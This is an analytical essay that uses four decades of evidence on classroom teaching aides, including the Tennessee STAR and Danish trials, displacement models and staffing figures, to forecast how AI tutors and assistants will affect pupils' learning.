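# What evidence on classroom teaching aides predicts about AI assistants in schools

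## What aides and AI assistants do in schools

A teaching aide is a paid adult who works in a classroom alongside the teacher, usually without a teaching qualification. British schools call aides teaching assistants, while American schools call them paraprofessionals, teacher aides or instructional aides. For about forty years, researchers have measured whether pupils learn more when a class has an aide. Schools are now adopting AI assistants, meaning any generative AI tools that pupils or staff use for school work. Evidence on these tools covers only a few years. But schools hope they will bring many of the benefits once expected from aides, such as more attention for each child and less paperwork for the teacher, so the older evidence may help to predict the effects of AI assistants.

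### From clerical relief to teaching

The job of teaching aide in the United States began as a way to relieve teachers of paperwork. The number of children in school nearly doubled between 1949 and 1969, and districts could not find enough teachers. According to *Reclaiming the Promise*, a historian's essay for the American Federation of Teachers union, the Ford Foundation's solution was to hire mothers at very low pay for "non-teaching chores". It ran a pilot in Bay City, Michigan, from 1952 to 1957. Teachers' unions were sceptical at first, but accepted aides on the condition that districts put in writing that aides would not replace teachers.

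The work of aides changed in the 1960s. Anti-poverty campaigners in Harlem wanted schools to bring in local residents who knew the children's neighbourhood and often spoke their language at home. Congress and the Johnson administration wrote the hiring of aides into law, and American schools took on half a million between 1965 and 1975. New York City hired its first in 1967, partly to improve kindergarten teaching, so some American aides helped with teaching early on.

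England adopted classroom aides more slowly. *From Teacher Aides to Teaching Assistants* (Aylen, 2007) cites a union survey that found only 22% of schools using aides in class in 1962. Five years later the Plowden Report, an official review of primary education, recommended one trained full-time aide for every two infant classes. Schools did not employ aides in large numbers until around 2000. Meanwhile the usual title changed from "ancillary" to "non-teaching assistant", "classroom assistant" and finally "teaching assistant". Aylen, a former head teacher, thinks these titles reflect a real change in the role, from preparing children for learning to helping them learn.

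Schools began hiring aides in large numbers because of inclusion, the policy of teaching pupils with special educational needs (SEN) in ordinary classes. SEN is the British and Danish term for learning difficulties or disabilities that call for extra support. A teacher with a full class cannot sit beside one child all morning, so schools hired aides to do it. Blatchford, Russell and Webster, who ran the largest British study of aides, name inclusion as a principal reason for the growth worldwide. For England and Wales, they also cite a 2003 national agreement to cut teachers' workload.

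American figures point the same way. Among pupils covered by the federal disability law, the share spending at least four-fifths of the school day in ordinary classes rose from 48% in 2002 to 67% in 2023, according to Education Next's *The Propulsive Growth of Non-Teaching School Staff*. Its author, Aaron Smith of the Reason Foundation, a think tank, estimates that special education accounted for about 76% of the growth in aides between 2007 and 2023. The estimate is rough because it compares two federal counts that use different definitions of staff.

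Classroom aides end up teaching, because helping a struggling pupil involves explaining things. *Use of teaching assistants in schools* (CFE Research, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,715 aides in England. Of these, 70% said they gave general learning support in a teacher-led class most of the time, 56% said the same of one-to-one support, and 36% said the same of administration. Half spent most of their time on "interventions", which are extra sessions for pupils with additional needs. Nearly half covered classes for absent teachers at least some of the time.

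Interventions are often scripted or structured courses of lessons that an aide is trained to deliver to chosen pupils. This is a very different job from general help in class, where the aide may learn what the lesson is about only when the pupils do.

Official advice is to keep the roles of teacher and aide separate. In England, a charity that promotes the use of evidence in schools publishes guidance called *Deployment of Teaching Assistants*. In it, Whittaker, Mould and colleagues tell schools that aides should supplement the teacher, never replace them, and that the pupils who struggle most should get at least as much of the teacher's time as anyone else. They want to prevent displacement, which is when a pupil loses time with the teacher because a helper's time takes its place.

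### How many aides there are

The number of aides has grown much faster than the number of teachers. The American counts come from the National Center for Education Statistics' *Staff employed in public elementary and secondary school systems* (2020), except for the latest year's, which come from the National Center for Education Statistics (2023). The English counts come from the Department for Education's *School workforce in England*. All are full-time equivalents, so two half-time aides count as one.

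| State-funded schools | Aides | Teachers | Teachers per aide |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1969–70 | 57,418 | 2,016,244 | 35 |
| United States, 1980 | 325,755 | 2,184,216 | 6.7 |
| United States, 2000 | 641,392 | 2,941,461 | 4.6 |
| United States, 2022–23 | 905,181 | 3,228,895 | 3.6 |
| England, 2011–12 | 221,500 | 439,246 | 2.0 |
| England, 2025–26 | 295,183 | 466,372 | 1.6 |

The two oldest American counts of aides are only roughly comparable with the later ones, because the categories changed. The figure for 2000 is consistent with *Teacher aides and students' academic achievement* (Gerber, Finn and colleagues, 2001), which reported "more than 600,000" aides in American schools. *Teacher Assistants*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide to the occupation, gives a much larger figure of 1,463,000 for 2025. This figure counts jobs, including those in private schools and childcare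 centres; local public schools account for 72% of it.

The number of aides in English schools roughly trebled around the turn of the century, though sources disagree about when. Evans, in *School Support Staff*, reported 183,200 aides in about 2009, three times as many as in 1997. Blatchford and colleagues, writing in 2011, dated the trebling in England and Wales from 2000. Webster, Bosanquet and Blatchford (2020), in *Preparing teaching assistants for including all learners*, give figures for English mainstream schools alone of 79,000 in 2000 and 224,000 in 2017, not quite a trebling in seventeen years. They also judge that no other country has expanded the number and role of aides as far as England has. In the year to November 2025, English schools added another 6,200 aides and lost 1,900 teachers, mostly because there were fewer children of primary age.

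Aides are cheaper than teachers, but they still earn more than half as much. The median American aide earned $36,780 in May 2025, compared with $63,820 for a kindergarten or elementary school teacher.

### The AI tools, by who uses them

Gerber and colleagues sort aides' duties into clerical, instructional and non-instructional tasks. The scheme works for AI assistants too, up to a point.

AI tutors are AI assistants that pupils use for practice and explanation. Some pupils use a general chatbot, and others use a program the school has chosen, often with instructions to give a hint instead of the answer. The pupil types a question or a wrong answer and gets a reply within seconds, at any hour. This most resembles the one-to-one support that aides give, though an AI tutor that takes pupils through a fixed course of exercises is closer to a set programme.

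The OECD's *Generative AI as a teaching assistant* (2026) similarly compares AI with university teaching assistants, who are usually graduate students who mark work and lead discussions. Ryan Baker and co-authors write that AI can take over or extend administration, extra explanations, feedback on drafts, and answers to routine questions, with harder questions going to a human. They consider administration the easiest and least controversial task to hand over. Their list of tasks applies fairly well to schools, although the comparison with a class of seven-year-olds is loose because university students are adults who have chosen their course.

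AI assistants for teachers help with lesson planning, grading, communication and administration, according to Common Sense Media's risk assessment *AI Teacher Assistants*. American aides already take attendance, calculate grades and prepare materials, so much of this overlaps with their traditional clerical role. Some aides also contribute ideas for lessons, but teachers normally write the plans themselves, so a tool that writes them takes over part of the teacher's own work. This could lead to deskilling, in which people lose a skill, or never develop it, because someone or something else exercises it. Common Sense Media also worries that new teachers may lack the experience to tell a weak plan from a good one. It advises schools against using these tools to write support plans for disabled pupils, the group for whom schools hired most of their aides.

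Feedback tools can fall into either group. A tool that drafts comments on an essay for the teacher to edit is doing an assistant's marking, while one that sends its comments straight to the pupil is in effect an AI tutor.

The last kind of tool shows prompts to a human tutor during a session with a pupil, typically held by text chat. When the pupil makes a mistake, the tool reads the exchange and suggests what the tutor might write next, perhaps a simpler question or a hint. The tutor can send the suggestion, change it or ignore it. No aide task matches this well. The tutor, who often has no teaching qualification, resembles an aide, and the AI assistant guides the tutor roughly as a teacher's briefing or the script of a set programme guides an aide.

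Aides do some work that AI assistants don't do, such as watching the playground, calming a child who is about to lose their temper, and helping pupils with severe disabilities to eat.

### How researchers measure an effect on learning

Tests use different scales, so researchers convert effects into standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread. On most tests, about two-thirds of pupils score within one SD of the average. A gain of 0.1 SD moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

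Finding a fair comparison is the harder problem. Schools assign aides to struggling pupils, so simply comparing pupils with and without an aide makes aides look less effective than they are. The same comparison probably makes AI tutors look more effective than they are, because keen pupils are more likely to log in. A randomised trial avoids both biases by using chance to decide who gets the helper. The groups then start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute later differences to the helper.

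Even then, some pupils ignore what they are given. Suppose 1,000 pupils join a trial of an AI tutor, and a lottery offers it to 500 of them. At the end of the year, all 1,000 take the same test, which has a standard deviation (SD) of 10 points. Pupils who were offered the tutor average 51, and the others average 50. The effect of being offered the tutor is therefore 1 point, or 0.1 SD. This figure compares everyone who was offered the tutor with everyone who was not, whether or not they used it.

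Now suppose only 200 of the 500 ever logged in. If the offer had no effect on the other 300, and nobody in the comparison group used the tutor, the whole gain came from the users. Dividing the 1-point gain by the share who used the tutor, 0.4, gives an effect on users of 2.5 points, or 0.25 SD.

Comparing users with non-users directly overstates the tutor's effect if the users were stronger pupils to begin with. Suppose the 200 users would have averaged 53 without the tutor and average 55.5 with it, while the 300 non-users average 48. The gap between the groups is 7.5 points, or 0.75 SD, which is three times the true effect of 2.5 points on users. Companies that report how well their regular users do are often reporting a gap of this kind.

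A school system deciding whether to buy licences for everyone needs to know the effect of offering the tool, because it pays for unused licences too. The effect on users is more informative about whether the tool can teach.

An aide usually joins a whole class, so trials of general classroom help tend to assign whole classes or schools rather than individual pupils, and the results include any effect on pupils the aide never speaks to. In AI trials, anyone in the comparison group with a phone can use a chatbot at home, and this shrinks the measured effect towards zero. Aide trials don't have this problem because nobody in the comparison group can bring in an aide unnoticed.

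Finally, it matters whether pupils take a test with their helper, human or AI, or unaided. In an example invented by Whittaker and colleagues, an aide sits beside a girl called Amy in an English lesson and gives her ready-made sentences, numbered so that she can arrange them into a paragraph. Amy barely understands the words in it when the teacher talks to her about the work. A mark for that paragraph would reflect the aide's work as well as Amy's. An AI tutor can produce the same result in a few seconds, and pupils can use one this way without any adult knowing. Better work with help may be worth having for its own sake, as with a calculator, but only an unaided test shows what the pupil has learned. An unaided test some months later shows whether the learning lasted.

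### When an old helper is a guide to a new one

An aide can attend to only a few pupils at a time, while an AI tutor can answer the whole class at once, and adding another pupil costs very little. Current AI assistants also know most school subjects better than most aides do. But an aide can see that a child has stopped writing and walk over, while an AI tutor usually waits for the child to type something.

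Whether these differences spoil the comparison depends on why aides had the effects they did. A trial might find that pupils with an aide learn no more than pupils without one. If this was because the aide explained fractions badly, the result is a poor guide to a tool that explains them well. But the result should hold for any tool that takes the teacher's place, however good its explanations, if the cause was that pupils saw less of their teacher. Applying a finding about aides to AI assistants therefore requires knowing what caused it and whether the same cause is at work with an AI assistant.

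## How an extra helper can raise or lower learning

Economists treat schooling as a kind of production. The output is what a pupil learns in a year, and the inputs are the teacher's time, any helper's time, materials, and the pupil's own effort and earlier knowledge. Adding a helper can raise learning, but it can also lower it, because the school day has a fixed length and time with the helper replaces time spent on something else.

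Bulman and Fairlie (2016), in *Technology and Education*, set out this reasoning for school computers, and it also applies to other helpers. In their model, a school's total spending on computers and everything else cannot exceed its budget, and computer time and ordinary teaching together cannot exceed the time available for lessons. If a school has already found the best mix, a push towards more computers will either leave learning unchanged or reduce it. Real schools may not have found the best mix, so theory alone can't predict whether more computers would raise or lower learning.

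Bulman and Fairlie also point out that in many studies, schools get extra money for the technology or extra lesson time to use it. These studies are more likely to find a benefit because the schools don't have to take that money or time from something else. For the same reason, a school that gives up something else to afford an aide may do worse than the schools in a trial that paid for one.

### Dividing the work

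Suppose that in an hour a teacher can either prepare 12 worksheets or teach a small group well enough to raise its marks by 6 points. An aide can either prepare 10 worksheets or raise the marks by 2 points. The teacher is better at both jobs, but gives up half a point for each worksheet, while the aide gives up only a fifth of a point. The class therefore does best if the aide prepares the worksheets and the teacher teaches. This is an example of comparative advantage, the principle that people should do the tasks for which they give up the least, even if someone else could do those tasks better.

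By this reasoning, it made sense for American aides to do clerical work, as they originally did. Some schools now apply the idea more flexibly. CRPE, an American education research centre, describes a staffing model in which two to six adults, who may include aides, share one large group of pupils and divide the roles by each person's strengths.

Comparative advantage is less helpful for deciding what an AI assistant should do, because its hours, unlike an aide's, are not scarce. Pupils' time and the teacher's attention are still scarce, so the most important consideration is how pupils and teachers would otherwise have spent the time they give to the tool.

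Economists also call two inputs complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. An aide who keeps a restless group settled is a complement to the teacher, because the whole class can then hear the teacher's explanation. An aide who explains the lesson again to a pupil at the back is partly a substitute, because the teacher has less reason to go over to that pupil. The same aide can be both in one lesson.

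### How displacement works

Suppose a helper spends *h* minutes with a pupil. Let *qT* be what the pupil learns in a minute with the teacher, *qH* in a minute with the helper, and *qS* in a minute of solitary work. The pupil learns *h* × *qH* in the helper's company. To find out what the helper added, one has to subtract what the pupil would have learned in those minutes anyway. If a share *s* of them would have been with the teacher and the rest alone, then

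gain = *h*[*qH* − *s*·*qT* − (1 − *s*)·*qS*]

As long as a minute with the teacher is worth more than a minute alone, this gain is positive only if

*s* < (*qH* − *qS*) / (*qT* − *qS*)

The top of the fraction is how much more a pupil learns with the helper than alone, and the bottom is how much more the pupil learns with the teacher than alone. So a helper who is only slightly better than working alone can replace very little teaching before the pupil learns less overall.

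Suppose a minute with the teacher is worth 1 to a pupil, a minute with the helper 0.6 and a minute alone 0.4, and the helper stays for 20 minutes. The pupil breaks even if 0.2/0.6, or one-third, of the helper's time replaces time with the teacher and the rest replaces time alone. With the same helper, if half replaces teacher time, the pupil's gain is 20 × (0.6 − 0.5 − 0.2) = −2, the equivalent of losing two minutes with the teacher. If a fifth replaces teacher time, the gain is 20 × (0.6 − 0.2 − 0.32) = +1.6, the equivalent of 1.6 extra minutes with the teacher.

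The table shows the same calculation for a worse helper and a better one. All the numbers are invented and show only how the parts of the formula interact.

| Share of helper's time that replaces the teacher | Helper worth 0.3 a minute | Helper worth 0.6 a minute | Helper worth 0.9 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | +4 | +10 |
| One-fifth | −4.4 | +1.6 | +7.6 |
| Half | −8 | −2 | +4 |
| All | −14 | −8 | −2 |

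The helper worth 0.3 lowers learning even if it replaces no teaching, because the pupil would learn more alone. An aide who supplies the answers could have this effect, and so could a laptop with games on it. Bulman and Fairlie discuss a model in which pupils spend part of their computer time on distractions. If a third of the time with the helper worth 0.6 is spent on distractions, the helper's average value falls to 0.4, the same as working alone.

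At the other extreme, a helper does no harm if it fills time that pupils would otherwise waste. In another model that Bulman and Fairlie describe, pupils wait while the teacher helps somebody else. A computer program that occupies them then is worth having even if it teaches them only a little.

### What the minutes are worth in practice

Nobody can measure these values exactly, but teachers have estimated them. In *What do teachers want?*, Deneus and Ooghe (2025) asked 121 primary teachers in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, how far each pupil would progress in maths with one more hour a week, on a 100-point scale. On average, the teachers expected 13.3 points from an hour of individual explanation, 7.9 from whole-class teaching and 4.2 from self-study. If individual explanation counts as 1, whole-class teaching is worth about 0.6 and self-study about 0.3.

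These are beliefs, and teachers may overrate their own teaching. Still, the gap between 13.3 and 7.9 suggests that it matters which kind of teaching the helper displaces, because a pupil loses far more per minute by missing the teacher's individual attention than by missing part of a talk to the whole class.

Solitary work can also be useful. *Teachers' use of class time and student achievement* (2023) looked at secondary school classes in England preparing for GCSEs, the national exams at 16. Pupils scored higher in maths when their teacher gave more class time to individual practice and assessment, and higher in English when more time went to discussion and work with classmates. The study did not assign the activities at random, but it gives a reason to expect a talkative helper to be less useful in a maths lesson.

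Trials of older teaching software test the formula more directly, because the researchers controlled what the software replaced. In *Isolating the "Tech" from Edtech*, Ma, Fairlie and colleagues compared software with pencil-and-paper practice among more than four thousand schoolchildren in rural China. The programme as a whole helped, but the software added little or nothing beyond the paper practice. In the formula, *qH* was close to *qS*, and most of the benefit came from extra practice.

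Bettinger, Fairlie and colleagues (2023), in *Diminishing Marginal Returns to Computer-Assisted Learning*, tested software as a replacement for some of third-graders' ordinary homework in 343 Russian schools. One group was assigned about 45 minutes a week on the software, another about 90 minutes, and the rest none. The lower dose raised scores in maths and language. Doubling it brought no further gain in maths and reduced the benefit in language. A pupil's first minutes with a helper can therefore be worth more than later ones, but the formula gives every minute equal weight. A short trial of an AI tutor with twenty-minute sessions may poorly predict what happens when pupils use it all morning.

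The largest loss came from a computer program that took the teacher's place. In *Complement or Substitute?* (2008), Linden tested the program in Indian primary schools, some of which used it during the school day and others outside school hours. The study covered 2,156 pupils in 60 schools, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network. Pupils whose computer time replaced lessons learned 0.57 standard deviations less than they would have otherwise, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 28th. Linden concluded that the effect depended critically on how schools used the program. Bettinger and colleagues report the same general pattern in other studies, where software often brings large gains when added to ordinary teaching but often brings none when it replaces that teaching.

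Human helpers can add teaching time too. In *Augmenting state capacity for child development* (Ganimian, Muralidharan and Walters, 2024), adding a worker to public preschool centres in India doubled total instruction time. After 18 months, children enrolled at the start were ahead by 0.13 SD in maths and 0.10 SD in language. Gains were larger among children who stayed in the programme, at 0.28 SD in maths and 0.46 SD in language. An extra adult is most likely to help where there is little teaching to displace, as in these centres.

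### What happens to the rest of the class

The calculations so far cover only the pupil with the helper. When the helper replaces some of that pupil's time with the teacher, the teacher can spend those minutes on others. If the teacher gives a fraction *r* of them to a classmate who would otherwise have been working alone, the classmate gains *r*·*s*·*h*·(*qT* − *qS*).

In the example where half of the helper's 20 minutes replace time with the teacher, the teacher has ten free minutes. If the teacher gives all ten to a classmate, that classmate gains 10 × (1 − 0.4) = 6. The helped pupil loses 2, so the two together gain 4. If the teacher gives the classmate only three of the ten minutes, the classmate gains 1.8, slightly less than the helped pupil loses.

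When the teacher reuses every released minute in this way, the share *s* drops out of the total, which is *h*(*qH* − *qS*). Displacement then changes how learning is divided among the pupils but not the class total. A trial that reports only class averages could therefore show a benefit even though the pupils who had the helper fell behind.

Deneus and Ooghe found that most teachers divide their time as if they cared more about progress by weaker pupils. This helps explain why displacement can happen even with conscientious teachers, who may reasonably go to the next weakest pupil when they see a helper beside the weakest.

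Whether teachers use the time a helper frees well is less certain. Betts and Shkolnik (1999), in *The Behavioral Effects of Variations in Class Size*, examined 2,170 American maths classes and found that teachers of smaller classes shifted time from group teaching to individual help. However, even a large reduction in class size changed the division of their time by only a few percentage points. Managing a helper also takes up some of the time the teacher gains.

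### When pupils or teachers do less

The values in the formula depend on effort, and a helper can change how hard people work. *Course design in the age of AI* (Davies, 2026) models a pupil who can either work on a task or delegate it to AI. Only working on it takes effort and builds skill. The pupil cares about the finished product but not the skill, so he delegates whenever that leaves him better off today.

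Suppose a pupil working at his best would earn 10 marks on a task where only effort counts, but he dislikes the effort as much as losing 5 marks. Doing the work himself is then worth a net 5 marks to him. An AI assistant that earns him 6 marks for no effort leaves him better off, so he hands over a task that he could have done better himself. Under Davies's assumption about how burdensome effort is, a pupil gains from delegating such tasks whenever the AI's work is more than half as good as his own.

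Teachers can respond by redesigning the tasks, but in the model pupils still learn less than they would have without the temptation. Davies then allows AI to make effort more productive as well. As the AI improves, strong pupils use it to get further and learn faster, while weak pupils use it to avoid work and learn more slowly. This result depends on the assumption that pupils give no weight to their future skill. In practice, many pupils do care about it, and parents and exams make the others think about it.

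Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, use a similar but more optimistic model. In it, AI tutoring makes students' reading and searching more productive, but AI also writes essays, which gives students less reason to learn the material. The overall effect depends on which is larger. In their experiment with 211 American undergraduates, the tutoring benefit was larger on average.

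A fall in the teacher's effort would affect every pupil. If a teacher who relies on a helper prepares less, and 40 minutes of class teaching become 5% less valuable, each pupil loses the equivalent of two minutes with the teacher. That is more than the 1.6 minutes one pupil gained in the favourable example above. Conversely, if an AI assistant takes over paperwork and the teacher uses the time to plan better lessons, a 5% improvement would benefit every pupil, even if none of them uses the tool.

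### Why an aide who costs nothing might do harm

Deal and Stone (2018), in *Do Teacher Aides Help or Hurt Student Achievement?*, interpret two large American studies, one of them based on the Tennessee experiment Project STAR, as finding mostly negative effects of aides. This puzzled them because the aides had cost the schools nothing, so the schools had given up no other resources to pay for them. They suggest that an aide complements an experienced teacher but burdens an inexperienced one. A teacher with an aide has to plan for two adults, choose the aide's tasks and supervise the work, and a beginner may do this badly.

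They tested the idea on the records of fourth- and fifth-graders in Oregon from 2009 to 2015, covering 928 schools and about 100,000 pupils a year. Their model lets the effect of aides vary with the average experience of a school's teachers. In the fuller version, having one full-time aide per teacher is associated with scores 0.06 SD higher in schools where teachers average 11.4 years of experience, 0.02 SD higher at 9.7 years (the state average), and 0.02 SD lower at 8 years. Based on the coefficients, the difference is zero at about 8.6 years.

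The study can't show what happened in any particular classroom, because the records don't link pupils to their teachers or aides. Aides were also not assigned to schools at random. Deal and Stone found that the current number of aides did not predict pupils' scores from the year before, which supports a causal reading. They also calculated an effect of −0.18 SD for teachers with no experience and noted that it closely matches the results from Tennessee. That match is weak support because the estimate for zero experience lies far outside the data. Average experience in most Oregon schools was between 8 and 11.4 years.

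Even at ordinary levels of experience, the effects are small. But the explanation is plausible, and it fits Common Sense Media's worry about new teachers who rely on AI lesson plans. The pattern could also be reversed for an AI assistant, if its suggestions supply knowledge that a new teacher lacks.

### Six forecasts for AI in schools

The arguments above, together with the record of aides, suggest six forecasts. Each would fail if the evidence turned out in a particular way.

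1. A helper added without any change in people's tasks will have little effect on average learning. New Zealand's Education Review Office summarises research on aides in everyday classes in these terms: pupils who have one do no better on average than pupils who don't. But some good evidence points the other way. Andersen, Beuchert and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Teacher's Aides in the Classroom*, ran a trial in 105 Danish schools and found that aides raised test scores, whether or not they had a teaching degree. For AI, the forecast fails if several trials simply hand out a tool and find that scores on unaided tests rise by 0.1 SD or more.

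2. A set programme that comes on top of ordinary teaching will work, but less well at scale. Johnson, McNally and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching assistants, computers and classroom management*, found that aides with training in a tightly structured reading course raised the scores of five- and six-year-olds. The paper version did more good than the computer version, and the benefit lasted better. As for scale, Vanacore, Closser and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors*, note that many tutoring programmes lose some of their effect as they grow, apparently because the quality of tutoring drops. An AI programme that helped each of 50,000 pupils as much as it had helped the first 500 would contradict the forecast, as would a run of careful small trials with no benefit.

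3. Weaker pupils will lose contact with their teacher. Schools direct help to the pupils who struggle, so these pupils have the most teacher time to lose, and the English observation study of aides found this pattern. To test it for AI, researchers would have to time teachers' conversations with pupils before and after an AI tutor arrives. If the weakest pupils get as much of the teacher as before, or more, the forecast is wrong. Test scores alone can't settle it, since a good tutor might make up for the lost contact.

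4. Help aimed at finishing work will raise output more than unaided learning. The forecast fails if pupils do as well without the helper as they did with it. Contractor and Reyes provide an early test that partly counts against it. Students with access to AI wrote essays that graders rated 0.34 SD higher, and a week later, without AI, their essays were still 0.24 SD better. So output did rise more, but most of the advantage lasted. It did not last for the few students who had mainly used AI to write for them. The conditions were also favourable: everyone had the same 35 minutes, and nobody could go home early by finishing sooner, as a pupil with homework can.

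5. Staff will report relief whether or not pupils learn more. A teacher notices at once that the marking is done, but can't see what the class would have learned without the tool. If relief turned out to be common only in schools where learning also improved, staff surveys would be a better guide to learning than this forecast implies. It would fail more simply if the tools brought so much checking and correcting that staff felt no relief.

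6. Additions will become replacements when money is short. Deal and Stone mention pressure on budgets as one reason why American schools took on so many aides. But a squeeze can also remove the helpers. Hemelt, Ladd and Clifton (2021), in *Do Teacher Assistants Improve Student Outcomes?*, studied cuts to aides in North Carolina during a recession, and found that aides had been good for pupils' achievement. That result also weighs against the forecast of little average effect. The test for AI is a period of falling budgets. If schools with AI assistants then keep as many teachers and aides per pupil as similar schools without them, the forecast is wrong.

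Some trials of AI don't bear directly on the first forecast because they change much more than the tool. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors had to propose before the lottery how they would use AI in their course, and carry out the proposal if their class was in the treatment group. A good result from such a trial supports redesigning a course around AI, but doesn't show that access alone is enough. Instructors also needed a verifiable way to keep AI out of tests, because a ban in the syllabus couldn't guarantee that scores reflected learning.

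### Where the comparison with aides could fail

AI assistants differ from aides in six ways that could upset these forecasts.

Subject knowledge is the most hopeful difference between AI tutors and aides. If an AI tutor explains fractions better than an aide can, *qH* rises and the tutor can replace more teaching before pupils lose. If pupils learn more from a minute with the tutor than from a minute with the teacher, replacing the teacher doesn't harm learning. The LearnLM team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, ran a small trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils who chatted with an AI tutor solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who chatted with human tutors. People checked the AI's messages before pupils saw them, so the trial didn't test an AI tutor working alone. Still,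 the result gives a reason to doubt the forecast of little average effect. Weaker pupils might still see less of their teacher, but the loss would matter less for their learning.

Price mainly affects the forecast about replacement. A school short of money can save a meaningful amount by letting an aide go. Cancelling an AI licence saves little, so cuts are more likely to fall on staff, and the school can point to the tool to justify them. AI's low price also removes much of the budget trade-off, but not the limit on time.

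An AI tutor is also always available, and every pupil can use one at the same time. Displacement could therefore spread from the weakest pupils to the whole class, which might narrow the gap in teacher contact predicted in the third forecast. At home, this availability mainly affects the forecast about output, because pupils can get help at ten in the evening, when they want to be finished and no adult is watching.

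An AI tutor has neither an aide's personal relationship with a child nor an adult's authority. Vanacore and colleagues review research linking warm, supportive tutoring relationships to higher motivation and achievement, and warn that pupils may respond differently to the same words from a machine. An aide can also tell a child to put the phone away. Without an adult to do this, many pupils may stop using the programme, which makes the forecast of weaker effects at scale more likely to hold. The lack of a relationship could also help, because some pupils may find it less embarrassing to ask a machine the same question three times.

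A widely used AI tutor can also spread errors further than an aide can. If it teaches a wrong method for subtraction, thousands of classes learn the same mistake in the same week, rather than just one. Vanacore and colleagues cite a study in which experts discarded between 25% and 47% of the maths hints that GPT-3.5 wrote, depending on the topic. That model is several generations old, so the rate is weak evidence about current ones, but even rare errors spread widely when every school uses the same tool. Scale can also make errors easier to fix, since one update can remove a fault that would take years to train out of thousands of aides.

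Finally, AI improves rapidly. Old trials of aides remain relevant because an aide today has much the same abilities as one in 1985, but the students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment used GPT-4o, which was already well behind the best models by the time the results appeared. Models that explain better could overturn the forecast of little average effect within a few years. Better models could also strengthen the forecast about output, because pupils are more tempted to copy from a tool that does better homework. In Davies's model, the weakest pupils are the ones who then learn less.

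## Randomised trials that added an aide to an ordinary class

Two large randomised trials bear on the first forecast, that adding a helper without changing anyone's tasks does little for average learning. In both, schools added an aide to ordinary classes and mostly let staff decide what the aide should do. A trial in Tennessee in the late 1980s found almost no benefit, but one in Denmark in 2012–13 found a clear benefit in reading.

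### Tennessee: an aide or a smaller class

*The State of Tennessee's Student/Teacher Achievement Ratio (STAR) Project*, by Word, Johnston and colleagues, traces Project STAR to 1985, when the state's legislators became interested in smaller classes. They had heard about Prime Time, an Indiana programme that reduced class sizes in the first years of school, and about a modest project in one Nashville school. A review of earlier research suggested that classes had to shrink to about 15 pupils before learning noticeably improved, but critics objected that some of its "small classes" were really tutoring groups. Because smaller classes would be so expensive, Steve Cobb, a state representative, wanted a well-designed study before Tennessee committed to them. The legislature provided $3 million for the first year and allowed the study to test other measures too, including aides.

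Indiana's experience is weaker evidence. The state did not assign small classes or aides at random, so schools may have put aides in the classes that were hardest to teach.

The Tennessee trial followed children from kindergarten in 1985–86 to third grade in 1988–89. The researchers randomly assigned them to a small class of 13 to 17 pupils, a regular class of 22 to 25, or a regular class with a full-time aide. They compared classes within the same school, so differences between rich and poor schools could not distort the results.

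The economist Alan Krueger analysed the scores of about 11,600 pupils in *Experimental Estimates of Education Production Functions* (1999). Aides made little difference to scores. Children in small classes were about four percentile points ahead after their first year, and their lead grew by about one point in each later year. Word and colleagues report that fewer children in small classes had to repeat a year.

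The small classes did better even though they had fewer adults per child. A small class has one adult for every 15 pupils, while a class of 23 with a teacher and an aide has one for every 11 or 12. The result suggests that a second, less qualified adult is a poor substitute for more of the teacher's time.

Gerber and colleagues looked more closely at the aides and concluded that aides had "little, if any, positive effect", except that children who had spent two or three years in classes with an aide read better. This might be a real benefit that takes time to build up, but it was the only positive result among many comparisons. When there is no true effect, about one comparison in twenty will look significant by chance.

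They described the rest as "a plethora of negative findings", which could mean either that aides brought no benefit or that they did harm. Deal and Stone took the view that aides did harm, and the previous section gave their explanation. Krueger's finding of little effect fits the reading that aides brought no benefit.

Gerber and colleagues also compared aides by whether their work was clerical, instructional or non-instructional, and found no difference in pupils' achievement. This counts against the idea that aides would help if they only taught more, or only taught less. But the aides' duties were not randomly assigned. If teachers with struggling classes more often asked their aides to teach, the comparison would make teaching by aides look less useful than it was. According to the same study, many American aides were also doing work for which they were ill-prepared.

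Some second- and third-grade teachers in the trial took an in-service course, but Word and colleagues concluded that it had not improved their pupils' achievement either.

### How far Tennessee's flaws could hide a benefit

Two flaws in the trial affect the results for aides much more than those for small classes. The first is that, after kindergarten, the schools randomly reassigned pupils between the regular classes and the classes with an aide. Chance still decided who had an aide each year, so comparisons within a single year remained fair, but comparisons over several years became harder to interpret.

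Suppose that each year with an aide adds 0.04 SD to a child's score and that the gain lasts. Without the reassignment, first-graders in aide classes would have had an aide for two years and would lead the others by 0.08 SD. If half of each group switched, children in aide classes would have averaged 1.5 years with an aide and those in regular classes 0.5 years, so the lead would be only 0.04 SD.

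The other flaw is that some regular classes had a part-time aide. If regular classes had an aide for a third as many hours as the aide classes, the trial would measure only two-thirds of an aide's effect, assuming every hour has the same effect. A true effect of 0.06 SD would appear as 0.04 SD.

Flaws of this size could hide a small benefit but not easily a large one, since a true effect of 0.15 SD would still show up as 0.10 SD. Tennessee's result is therefore good evidence against large benefits from general classroom help, but much weaker evidence that the benefit is exactly zero.

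### Denmark: the same money for two kinds of aide

The Danish trial arose because local authorities did not know how best to support teachers after a 2012 law encouraged schools to teach more pupils with SEN in ordinary classes. Andersen, Beuchert-Pedersen and colleagues published the first results for the Ministry of Education in *2L Rapport* (2014). Researchers invited every local authority, and 68 of them put forward 577 schools. The team chose 18 authorities, grouped their schools by expected test scores, and drew lots within each group.

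The main trial compared two kinds of aide in sixth grade, where pupils are about 12 or 13. The aide had to have a teaching degree in one group of 35 schools and could not have one in another 35. A further 66 schools served as the comparison group. Both kinds of aide cost 156,000 kroner (about $25,000) per class. Aides without a degree cost less per hour and had less preparation time, so the same money paid for more time in class. The minimum was 10.5 lessons a week for aides with a degree and 14.5 for those without, for three-quarters of the school year.

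The researchers set few other rules because they thought too little was known to justify a detailed protocol. Schools chose the subjects and the aides' tasks, but had to aim the help at Danish, maths, well-being or inclusion. The trial is therefore a fairly good guide to what happens when a school receives an aide with few instructions.

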